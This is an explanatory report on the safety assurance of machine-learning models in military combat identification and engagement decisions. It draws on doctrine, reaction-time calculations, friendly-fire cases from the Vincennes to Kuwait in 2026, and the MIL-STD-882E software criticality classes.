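# Safety assurance of machine learning in combat identification and weapon engagement decisions

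## How a target is identified and engaged, and how little time there is

Combat identification means establishing whether a detected object is friendly, hostile, neutral or civilian, well enough to decide whether to fire at it. An engagement is the use of a weapon against a particular target. For decades, armed forces have used computers for part of both tasks, mostly with rules that engineers wrote by hand. They are now adding machine learning models, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Safety assurance means producing evidence that such a system is safe enough for a stated use.

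Two kinds of identification error matter. A false hostile is a friendly, neutral or civilian object that a crew or its equipment wrongly identifies as hostile. It can lead to fratricide (a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces) or to civilian deaths. A missed hostile is an attacker that the crew identifies as something else, or identifies too late. Waiting for more evidence makes a false hostile less likely but a missed hostile more likely, and in air defence the crew may be able to wait only seconds.

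In February 2026 Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that a learned model had generated an independent combat identification on the display of an F-35 fighter during a flight trial, which the company described as a first. Following one engagement from beginning to end helps show what such a model contributes and what depends on it.

### From first detection to assessment

American targeting doctrine, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), divides an engagement into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The steps overlap, and a single ship or aircraft may carry out most of them alone, for example when an unknown object flies towards a warship.

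The first step is detection, which turns radar echoes, infrared energy or radio emissions into a contact, an indication that something is present at a particular bearing and range. A learned model can help by separating real objects from sea clutter, weather and birds.

The system then combines successive detections into a track, a running record of one object's position, speed, course and assigned identity. Because the identity is attached to the track, a tracking mistake can cause an identification mistake. If two aircraft cross and the software confuses them, the label "friendly" may end up on the wrong one. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, links the risk of such mix-ups to evidence that is often sparse, hidden in the battlefield, or both. When a crew loses the track, it has to fix the object's position again and may have to find the object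 again.

Classification by type takes measured features of the object and produces a type, such as airliner, fighter or cruise missile, or a list of candidate types with scores. Learned models are best known for image and signature recognition, so this is the obvious step at which to use one.

An object's type is not enough to determine its allegiance, because opposing air forces may fly the same aircraft and a civilian truck looks much like one requisitioned for military use. Identification by allegiance therefore combines the type with replies to radio challenges, the object's route and its point of origin, and assigns a label such as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* adds intent as a level of identification, after allegiance and platform type. Intent can differ when allegiance and type are the same, as with an enemy patrol aircraft heading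 home and one beginning an attack run.

The decision whether to fire depends on factors including the target's label, the rules of engagement, the law of war, lists of protected sites, the weapons within reach and an estimate of harm to bystanders. For air defence, the Joint Chiefs of Staff publication *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) separates the authority to assign an identity, the authority to commit (to prepare to engage, for example by sending a fighter to intercept) and the authority to fire. Committing and firing remain separate decisions even when one unit has the authority for both. Learned models can rank threats or propose a weapon at this stage.

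During engagement, the ship fires a weapon in response to an order. Identification continues while the weapon is in flight, because new information may change the decision. Assessment then uses sensor data from after the interception to judge whether the weapon hit or missed, and sometimes to recommend firing again. If a model mistakes debris for a surviving missile at this point, the ship wastes another interceptor.

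Johnson, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, split the same sequence into 28 functions and scored eight methods against each. They considered what output a function needs, what kind of learning the data allow, how well a user must be able to understand the result, and how many input features there are. For both "classify" and "identify" they recommended logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) and association rules. They did not include neural networks in the final map for any function. In their example scorecard, they marked neural networks down on explainability, among other things. The scores are the team's own subjective judgements, and the team tested no system. The scoring also favours methods suited to a short table of features. Raw images and radar returns do not take that form, so a designer who wants performance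 on such data will probably choose the methods that scored worst.

### Cooperative and non-cooperative identification

Cooperative identification relies on information sent by the object itself. The main method is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which an interrogator sends a coded radio signal and a transponder on a friendly aircraft or ship recognises it and sends back a valid reply. The military Modes 4 and 5 use encryption so that an enemy cannot easily fake the reply. In the other method, friendly units report their positions over a data link, and the air-defence system matches those reports to its own tracks.

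A valid IFF reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. A hostile aircraft would stay silent, but so would a friendly one with a broken transponder, an expired code or a transponder switched off to avoid revealing the aircraft's position. An ally may carry incompatible equipment. Airliners reply to civil interrogations but have no military codes, and some light aircraft carry no transponder at all. The interrogator cannot distinguish between these cases. How strongly silence suggests an enemy depends on how many friendly and civilian aircraft in the area would also fail to reply, and the IFF set provides no information about that. The procedures have also needed attention. In 2001 a Pentagon requirements council told the services to strengthen their use of Mode 4, which led to the ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat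 Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002).

The danger of this ambiguity depends on the standing orders. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at what it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a direct order. A broken transponder is therefore much more dangerous for a friendly pilot under "weapons free" than under "weapons tight".

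Non-cooperative identification uses features that can be observed without the object's cooperation. Engine blades modulate a radar echo, hot exhaust shows in infrared, a camera records a shape, and a radar set transmits a characteristic signal. A U.S. Air Force budget document for 2014 describes comparing such observations with a database of known objects. The comparison is only as good as the database. An aircraft missing from it has no correct match, but a poorly designed classifier may still return the nearest entry.

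An aircraft's behaviour also helps identify it. Commanders set safe corridors, altitudes and times, and treat an aircraft that keeps to them as friendly. They may presume an aircraft hostile if it breaks these rules and no other source has positively identified it. This method, called procedural identification, is quick and needs few resources, but a lost or damaged friendly aircraft can also break the rules, and an enemy who has learned the corridor can follow them. Crews may also extend one aircraft's identity to others flying in formation with it, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff liken to "guilt by association". The Joint Chiefs let the commander decide whether to accept these weaker methods, and the greater risk of friendly fire, when a large raid makes it more dangerous to let one attacker through.

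Systems usually combine these sources. *Combat Air Identification Fusion Algorithm (CAIFA)* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2003) described a prototype that used Bayesian updating, a rule for revising probabilities as evidence arrives, to estimate allegiance, nationality, platform type and intent. By 2018, according to *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, naval and ground-based air-defence systems already used a standard process of this kind. Such fusion does not require a learned model, since engineers can specify the probabilities themselves. Farrell objects that the operator's display has to convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance, and a single probability can blur them. For example, "50 per cent hostile" might mean that good evidence points both ways or that there is hardly any evidence. The belief model in his title can assign weight to "hostile or neutral"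 without dividing it between the two.

### Recommending and initiating

The F-35 trial is an example of a model that recommends. According to Lockheed Martin, the model resolved ambiguities among emitters. Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (2026) explains that these are usually radars and communications sets. The result went to the pilot's display, and the decision stayed with the pilot. Engineers then labelled new emitters, retrained the model within minutes and reloaded it for the next flight. The company paid for the work itself, and its announcement contains no error rates, so the trial shows that the model can run on the aircraft but gives little evidence of how often it is right. Fast retraining is attractive to an air force whose older aircraft can wait months for new threat data, but it also means that the model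 on the second flight differs slightly from the one tested before the first.

When a model initiates action, its output starts the next step without a fresh human decision. Other systems fall in between and act unless an operator objects in time. The US military uses software control categories to grade software partly by this difference.

A model's output can be advice or, in effect, an order to fire, depending on what the model is connected to. Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, and Patriot, the Army's air-defence missile system, can both assign identities automatically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that this saves work and time in a crowded sky but can lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians or accidental protection of an enemy. An automatic "hostile" label on a screen is advice, but it is in effect the order to fire if the crew has set the system to engage every hostile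 track that comes within a certain range. The classifier is the same in both cases, so an assurance case that covers only the classifier would miss the difference.

### The time budget for a sea-skimming missile

The pressure to let machines initiate comes largely from geometry. Radar travels in nearly straight lines and the Earth curves, so a missile flying a few metres above the waves stays hidden until it is close. With the usual allowance for the bending of radar waves in the atmosphere, which treats the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is, the horizon distance in kilometres is

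R ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height),

with both heights in metres. For an antenna at 20 m and a missile at 5 m this gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. RF Essentials' *Radar Horizon Calculation for Low-Altitude Detection* uses the same model with a 30 m antenna and gets 31.8 km, so a mast half as high again adds only about 4 km.

A subsonic missile at 306 m/s covers the 28 km in about 90 seconds, and a supersonic one at 850 m/s in about 33. The crew does not have all of that. Its interceptor must fly out and meet the missile at a safe distance, because, as Ousborne (1993), in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, points out, a very close interception risks showering the ship with debris. If the two meet at distance d from the ship, the time between detection and launch is at most

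(R − d) ÷ missile speed − d ÷ interceptor speed.

Suppose the interceptor averages 850 m/s, the last acceptable interception point is 5 km out, and the captain wants the chance of a second shot. The second interceptor needs about six seconds to reach that point, and it cannot leave until the first has hit or missed. Against the supersonic missile, the first interception must therefore happen 10 km out.

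| Missile speed | Time from horizon to ship | Left before launch, one shot | Left before launch, second shot kept possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 306 m/s | 90 s | 68 s | 60 s |
| 850 m/s | 33 s | 21 s | 9 s |

The times in the last two columns have to cover track formation, classification, identification, the decision, the launch and any processing delay inside the system. The second-shot figures also assume that the crew assesses the first shot instantly. The National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) gave a hypothetical surface-to-air system a reaction time of eight seconds. If that covers everything from detection to launch, which is how Ousborne uses the term, it would fit within the nine seconds and leave one second unused. The same hypothetical system had a missile averaging Mach 5, about 1,700 m/s at sea level. An interceptor that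 fast would raise the nine seconds to about 19, so a faster missile can add more time for identification than a somewhat faster classifier.

The calculation is optimistic in assuming detection as soon as the missile clears the horizon, because clutter near land and a small radar echo can delay it. But it may also underestimate the detection range. Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Naval Technology that supersonic missiles tend to fly higher than subsonic ones, and that ships may detect them at up to 50 nautical miles (about 93 km). A missile travelling at 850 m/s would take nearly 110 seconds to cover that distance. Unusual layers of air can also extend or shorten the radar horizon.

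Reaction times in combat against a different weapon have been of the same order. The destroyer USS Carney faced anti-ship ballistic missiles from the Houthi movement in Yemen during a deployment that ended in May 2024. These missiles arrive from high altitude, so their speed is more of a problem than the horizon. Her captain, Jeremy Robertson, put the whole sequence at "nine to 20 seconds", as Nieberg (2024) reported in *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*. In that time, the crew had to judge whether the missile was inbound and within reach, and make sure nobody was on deck.

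A target that leaves very little time to react can still be easy to identify. Hardly anything civilian flies 5 m above the sea at 850 m/s, so speed and height alone nearly identify such an object. An aircraft at medium altitude near a busy air route gives the crew minutes, but it is harder to identify because it resembles many harmless things. Both can appear on the same screen at once, since coastal areas are full of commercial aircraft and merchant ships. Ousborne's answer was for operators to manage the ship's weapons through doctrine set in advance, rather than try to react to each threat in real time. People then make the judgement before anyone has seen the target, so the preset rule has to be right for everything it might apply to, including airliners.

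### Drones and fleeting ground targets

Drone defence usually allows more time. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 50 m/s and first detected at 10 km takes 200 seconds to arrive, but if twenty arrive together, a single operator has ten seconds for each. A small drone may also look like a bird on radar, or like one of the defender's own drones, and many carry no military transponder, so the cooperative methods are of little use.

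Time pressure works differently on the ground. American doctrine distinguishes deliberate targeting, against targets that planners know of and have prepared actions against, from dynamic targeting, against targets that turn up or become available too late for the current plan. The joint commander approves a time-sensitive target for immediate response because it endangers friendly forces or civilians, or because it is valuable and will soon be gone. An older manual, *The Joint Targeting Process and Procedures for Targeting Time-critical Targets*, used "time-critical" for surface targets that call for rapid attack, and the term still describes them well. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that the same general standards of diligence apply to dynamic targeting, but that the attacker may know dynamic targets in less detail.

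A mobile missile launcher is the standard example. Staff can decide weeks ahead that launchers of this type are lawful and important targets. In the last few minutes, they still have to determine whether the vehicle on the screen is one of them and who is standing near it. A learned model can speed up the search through imagery, but the search may not be the main source of delay. In a passage that the U.S. Air Force reprints in its doctrine, the historian Benjamin Lambeth writes that technology cut some links between sensor and shooter from hours to minutes during the first six months of major combat in Afghanistan. He adds that an overloaded approval process lengthened the sequence as a whole, and some moving targets escaped.

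Letting the launcher escape is harmful, and the harm may be grave if it is about to fire. Even so, the commander can often choose to wait, unlike the crew of a ship with a missile 10 km away. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that in a limited operation the risk to civilians may call for slower and more detailed coordination, even against a time-sensitive target.

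## Misidentifications in combat, from the Vincennes to Kuwait

Four cases between 1988 and 2026 show how crews under this kind of pressure came to fire on harmless aircraft. American forces fired in the first three and an ally in the fourth. Nobody has shown that a learned model contributed to any of them. As far as the public record shows, the ships and batteries ran software with rules written by engineers, and the evidence in the fourth case points to a fighter pilot. The cases still help show what a learned model would face, because it would work with much the same sensors, data links and crews.

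### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled service to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles, which destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

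Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, compared the crew's memories with tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system. The tapes showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor and replying on the IFF mode that civil aircraft use. The crew had first labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" because it came from Iran. Then an operator reported a military IFF reply that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty thought the likely cause was a misplaced range gate, which sets the distance from which the equipment accepts replies. The operator had selected the airliner as it took off, and the gate stayed over Bandar Abbas after the plane flew on, so the equipment probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft at the airfield.

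Other crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed, as an attacker might. Fogarty attributed this to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort data to fit the situation they expect. Later analysts proposed a more technical cause. The airliner's track number had changed when two ships' systems merged their records of it, and the old number had passed to another aircraft that was descending. Anyone who called up the old number would have read out the height and speed of the wrong aircraft.

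The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. His crew sent repeated warnings, most on a military distress frequency that the airliner could not receive. The pilots did not answer the warnings sent on the civil frequency. A sailor who looked through the airline timetable missed the flight, which had left late. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain of a nearby American frigate, watching the same track, judged that it was not a threat.

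Aegis had the aircraft's correct altitude throughout. But the operators had to compare successive readings to tell whether it was climbing or descending, and nobody in the control room successfully checked the spoken reports against the radar data.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. According to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, the Tornado's track was labelled as an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar transmissions, and the F/A-18's track as a tactical ballistic missile.

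In both cases the system got the type of target wrong, which mattered more than usual. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot had no assigned air-defence role in the campaign. The batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles, and they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. If the system had classified either jet as an aircraft, the crew would have had no ordinary reason to fire at it, whether it was friendly or hostile.

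More is public about the Tornado. A British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they had to cover many weapons in use around the world, and that the jet's descent towards its base in Kuwait met them. The battery interrogated the aircraft and got no reply because the Tornado's IFF had failed. The battery's crew believed a missile was heading for their own radar and had about a minute to decide. They also lacked a piece of equipment that might have prevented the incident, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*.

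The Defense Science Board found weaknesses beyond one broken transponder. Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the panel said it remained puzzled why nobody had found the will to fix it. The links between Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar aircraft were also missing, as were the means of correlating tracks from different sensors, although the panel found that officials tended to assume these systems routinely exchanged and matched their tracks. A battery could therefore be "very much alone". Its closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak.

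The panel's third criticism was of how the Army operated the system. The protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach that would make sense under heavy missile attack. Over 30 days, however, about 60 American and allied batteries engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The panel estimated that the batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, enough for even a very rare failure to lead to a shootdown.

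The same automation had a good record against its intended targets. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas, and the panel counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. No attacking ballistic missile caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces. A commander deciding whether to slow the system down would have had to weigh this record against the deaths of the three airmen. In another misidentification, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

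Hawley counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units, of which two, or 18 per cent, were fratricides. The sample is too small to estimate the rate precisely, with an exact 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 52 per cent. His more useful evidence is that the Army already knew from a series of operational tests that the automated engagement logic could misclassify tracks. Developers did not fully address the problem in software upgrades, and operator training and battle procedures did not cover it. Crews continued to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

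Their training reinforced that belief. Hawley writes that after Patriot's apparent success against Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, its organisational culture emphasised "trusting the system without question", reacting quickly and engaging early. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training by rote drill and called the system "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, since they largely did what the Army had taught them.

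His account is broad and was written with the outcome known, and the Defense Science Board concedes that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. The test results are harder to dismiss as hindsight because they came before the shootdowns. Both the panel and Hawley's team wanted operators to have more control over firing decisions. The panel also wanted training scenarios to include surprises that crews had not been briefed on.

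### The USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet serving as a tanker, moments after its two crew members ejected. The second passed about 100 feet from the other aircraft. The cruiser also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire on it, as Air Force Times reported from the Navy's investigation.

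The cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, which they had reason to expect. In the preceding hours, the strike group had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to an official quoted in The War Zone's *F/A-18F Was Downed By Friendly Fire* (2024). Business Insider, which reviewed the investigation, reported some confusion about whether the attack was over.

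IFF should have identified the aircraft as friendly. But according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, sailors told investigators that the ship's equipment failed often and in several ways. Old replies stayed on the display, replies in the encrypted Mode 5 did not appear, and the system failed to match replies with tracks from the network ships use to share radar data. The article adds that the sailors on watch did not know the IFF was not working. They could easily take the absence of a friendly reply as information about the aircraft, when the cause was a fault aboard their own ship.

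Link 16, the data link over which friendly aircraft report their positions, was the obvious second source. It had performed poorly for weeks, and that evening it failed entirely from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The cruiser fired at 11.25 and 11.26 p.m. Greenwich time, more than two hours after the link returned, but investigators still listed a fault in the friendly position reports among the ship's deficiencies.

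Radar coverage was also limited. The Gettysburg had reduced the coverage of its main radar while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead had a fault. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), the watch in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs the ship's fighting, was changing shifts at around the same time. People who take over in the middle of an action have to work with the labels already on the screen without having seen how they were assigned.

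Knowledge of the flight plan might have made up for some of this, but the ship had taken no part in planning the night's strikes, and members of the watch team did not understand when or how the aircraft would return. The command had also switched some strike jets to air defence at short notice, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. Observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets therefore appeared as "unknown" when the crew expected missiles and no friendly aircraft. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and a shortage of tanker ships had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days.

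The Navy redacted much of the report, and press accounts do not give the time between the first "unknown" label and the first launch. According to those accounts, the second missile followed the first within about a minute. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols where the supposed missile had been. The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Other calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

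Accounts of the cause differ in emphasis. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, weak cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" (subordinates' readiness to challenge a decision), and does not mention equipment. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, although it describes the IFF malfunction. But the investigators' conclusion, as The War Zone quotes it, includes the condition of the IFF and the data links among the circumstances they weighed. They blamed the captain most because he could have understood and mitigated these faults. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s* (2025) reports that they also faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology.

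Before the investigation came out, The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* called the incident puzzling, partly because the Gettysburg had much better networking and sensor fusion than the Vincennes had in 1988. The investigation partly explains it, since fusion could add little while two of its main sources of friendly identity were unreliable. The IFF fault was not limited to the Gettysburg. A Navy officer told reporters that the interoperability problem existed "across the board", and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

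### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, on the third day of the American war against Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command (CENTCOM) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), and said that Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones had been attacking at the time.

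That wording led many to suspect a ground-based system such as Patriot. A day later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited unnamed sources who pointed to at least one Kuwaiti fighter. The Wall Street Journal then reported that a single Kuwaiti pilot had launched three missiles, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). Unconfirmed footage appears to show a shot from within visual range, likely with a heat-seeking missile. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) considered the footage probably genuine.

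CENTCOM does not appear to have published any findings from its investigation. After mid-June, *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026), an article for the defence publisher Janes, still described the single-pilot account as uncorroborated. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, counted the three jets as friendly-fire losses. That confirms the kind of loss but does not explain how it happened.

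Much less is public about the sensors than in the other cases. The Journal's source said that Kuwaiti radar had detected the jets flying towards Kuwaiti forces, who were already on edge because an Iranian drone had recently killed six American soldiers in the country. It is not clear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on, whether the Kuwaiti pilot interrogated them, or how long that pilot had to decide. A former American fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot usually interrogates the other aircraft and, without a friendly reply, then identifies it by eye. A silent transponder does not justify firing unless the aircraft also shows hostile intent.

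If the footage is genuine, the Kuwaiti pilot was close enough for a visual check and either skipped it or got it wrong. If one pilot shot down all three jets, that pilot may also have misidentified one and assumed the others were hostile because they were flying with it, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe as "guilt by association". Both inferences rest on incomplete evidence, as does the claim Iranian pilots made on state television in June that their low-level raid on an American camp had confused the Kuwaitis. The Iranian pilots had an obvious interest in taking credit, but CENTCOM's statement confirms that Iranian aircraft were attacking, so a Kuwaiti pilot could reasonably have expected to meet one.

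The title of New Lines Magazine's article links the incident to AI, but the article says the cause may not be known soon. There is no public evidence that a learned model was involved in the Kuwaiti decision.

### What a better classifier would change

Better recognition of aircraft type would have helped most clearly with Patriot. Its broad criteria put a descending jet in the same class as an anti-radiation missile, and a model trained on recorded flight paths of both might have separated them. On the Vincennes, Aegis measured the airliner's position, height and speed but could not identify its type. A recogniser using the shape of the radar echo might have distinguished an Airbus from a fighter about a third of its length. An F/A-18 returning to its carrier also differs from a cruise missile in size and usually in height and speed, although a recogniser on the Gettysburg would have had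 reduced radar coverage. Over Kuwait, type alone would have been strong evidence of allegiance, because Iran does not fly the F-15E.

Some of these gains do not require machine learning. An arrow showing whether a track is climbing would have contradicted the reports aboard the Vincennes. Engineers could have narrowed Patriot's missile criteria to the weapons Iraq was likely to have. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft. These measures are also easier to test than a trained model.

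In his history of Patriot, Hawley warns about relying on recognition. After tests exposed the misclassifications, developers kept looking for technical remedies, including more artificial intelligence and non-cooperative target recognition, while the hardware and crew together remained too unreliable at classifying and identifying tracks. The techniques of that period were arguably primitive compared with current ones, so their failure is weak evidence about how well a modern model would recognize targets. That difference does not answer Hawley's other complaints, about what developers told the crews and how the Army trained them.

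A new classifier would also receive incomplete data, and a fault like the one in the Gettysburg's IFF could make it greatly overestimate the odds that an aircraft is hostile. Suppose, for illustration, that hostile aircraft never reply to an interrogation and that, with healthy equipment, 2 per cent of friendly aircraft also fail to reply. Silence then multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50. If a fault aboard the ship hides the replies of 70 per cent of friendly aircraft, the correct multiplier is 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4. A model trained on data from ships with healthy equipment would still use 50, overstating the evidence by a factor of 35. Engineers could give the model a signal showing whether the IFF works, but only if some automatic test detects the fault. The sailors on watch could not have supplied the signal because they did not know about the fault.

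The same fault may also undermine a later safeguard. According to Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an unverified blog commentary, the Gettysburg's missile system automatically interrogates a target before launch and will not fire if it gets a valid Mode 5 reply. If that is right, the missile can still launch when the equipment loses the replies.

Wrong correlation causes a different problem, because the model receives real data that belong to another object. If a model on the Vincennes had taken the military reply from Bandar Abbas as a feature of the airliner's track, it might have returned "fighter" with high confidence, which would have been reasonable given its inputs. Software that looked for contradictions could have flagged the track as doubtful, because the airliner was also replying as a civil aircraft and climbing along an air route. The changed track number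 would have been harder to catch this way because, if later analysts are right, the mistake happened when a person typed or read a number, after any classifier would have run.

The problem of unshared warnings would also remain. The Patriot test results did not reach the crews. On the Gettysburg, sailors had seen the IFF fail repeatedly, but the information did not travel properly up the chain of command, and the plea to stop shooting came over a voice circuit that a classifier would not normally be connected to. Many ships in the fleet carried the same software and therefore the same IFF fault, and ships carrying copies of one learned model would likewise share its blind spots. When one ship noticed an error, all the others would need the warning, and somebody would have to be responsible for passing it on.

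Misplaced trust is the one cause of these misidentifications that a better classifier could make worse. Patriot crews had learned to trust a system that was usually right, and a more accurate system would give its operators even fewer chances to catch its mistakes. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, provide evidence of how strong this effect is. But telling crews to distrust their equipment would not have prevented all four cases. On the Vincennes, the radar showed the airliner's altitude correctly, but the crew acted on what their colleagues said the altitude was.

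## Why engagement functions fall in the strictest safety class

Engineers on American military programmes use MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), to decide how much checking software needs, based on how bad the harm could be and how much control the software has over it. Software that helps decide whether to fire a weapon nearly always falls in the strictest class or the one just below it. That includes software that only gives advice, if the operator has to act at once and cannot check the advice. A learned model is also least able to meet the requirements of the strictest class.

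### Severity of harm

The Department of Defense defines a mishap as an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. It sorts possible mishaps into four severity categories. A Catastrophic mishap could kill or permanently disable someone, cause significant, irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. A Critical one could leave someone with a permanent partial disability, hospitalize three people, or cost at least $1 million. The Marginal and Negligible categories cover lesser injuries and smaller losses.

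Mistakenly identifying an aircraft as hostile and launching a weapon at it almost always belongs in the top severity category, Catastrophic. A single death is enough for that rating, so the death of one pilot ranks the same as the deaths of all 290 people aboard Iran Air 655. The Gettysburg's missile killed nobody, but the loss was still Catastrophic because it destroyed a fighter worth far more than the $10 million threshold.

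Killing a friendly pilot can reasonably be called a mishap even when the missile launch was deliberate, because the crew meant to destroy an attacker, not a friendly pilot. For civilians, the Pentagon made the point more explicit in Change 1, an amendment issued in September 2023. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, the amendment added a definition of civilian harm that covers deaths and injuries from military operations. It also added civilian-harm requirements to the list that a programme must identify and pass on to its suppliers.

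A missed hostile fits the definition less well, because if an enemy missile gets through, the enemy intended the deaths. Engineers would normally treat the failure to stop it as poor performance, which other requirements cover. The safety process therefore counts deaths from false hostiles more readily than deaths from missed ones.

### Degree of control

For hardware, engineers combine severity with probability, which they can often estimate from failure records. "Improbable", the lowest probability level short of eliminating the hazard, generally means less than one in a million. A Catastrophic hazard at that level still counts as a medium risk.

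The Department of Defense considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, and rules out basing it on historical data. It therefore uses the software control category in place of probability. This category grades how much authority the software has and how much chance anyone or anything has to intervene. Severity and control category together give a software criticality index, from 1 (strictest) to 5.

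| Control category | What the software does | Index if the harm could be Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment with no possibility of planned, safe intervention | 1 |
| 2, Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 |
| 3, Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards for each hazardous condition | 2 |
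| 4, Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but no action is necessary to avoid a mishap | 3 |
| 5, No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and supplies no safety information | 5 |

The index determines the level of rigour, which is the analysis and testing the programme must carry out. It does not indicate how likely the software is to fail. At index 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety-specific tests. Index 2 leaves out the code analysis, and index 3 leaves out the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing further.

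### Three designs compared

Suppose a learned model on a warship labels tracks as hostile. In the simplest design, the model also fires on them automatically, and nobody can intervene. This design falls in category 1 and has an index of 1.

Another design fires unless an operator stops it, and its category depends on whether the operator has time to do so. Against a supersonic sea-skimming missile, the operator may have as little as nine seconds to notice the countdown, doubt the label, find evidence against it and press the button. If this is unrealistic, the operator has no effective veto and the design belongs in category 1. Against a slow drone 200 seconds away, the same software might qualify for category 2. A careful assessor would classify it by the fastest target it may face. At Catastrophic severity, the index is 1 in both categories.

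The model may also only advise an operator, who makes the decision. Category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term that the Department of Defense reserves for Marginal or Negligible harm. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021), a paper by Navy engineers, therefore treats category 3 as the least demanding category available when software supplies safety-critical information and the harm could be Catastrophic. The standard is not quite consistent here, because its matrix also has an entry for category 4 with Catastrophic harm.

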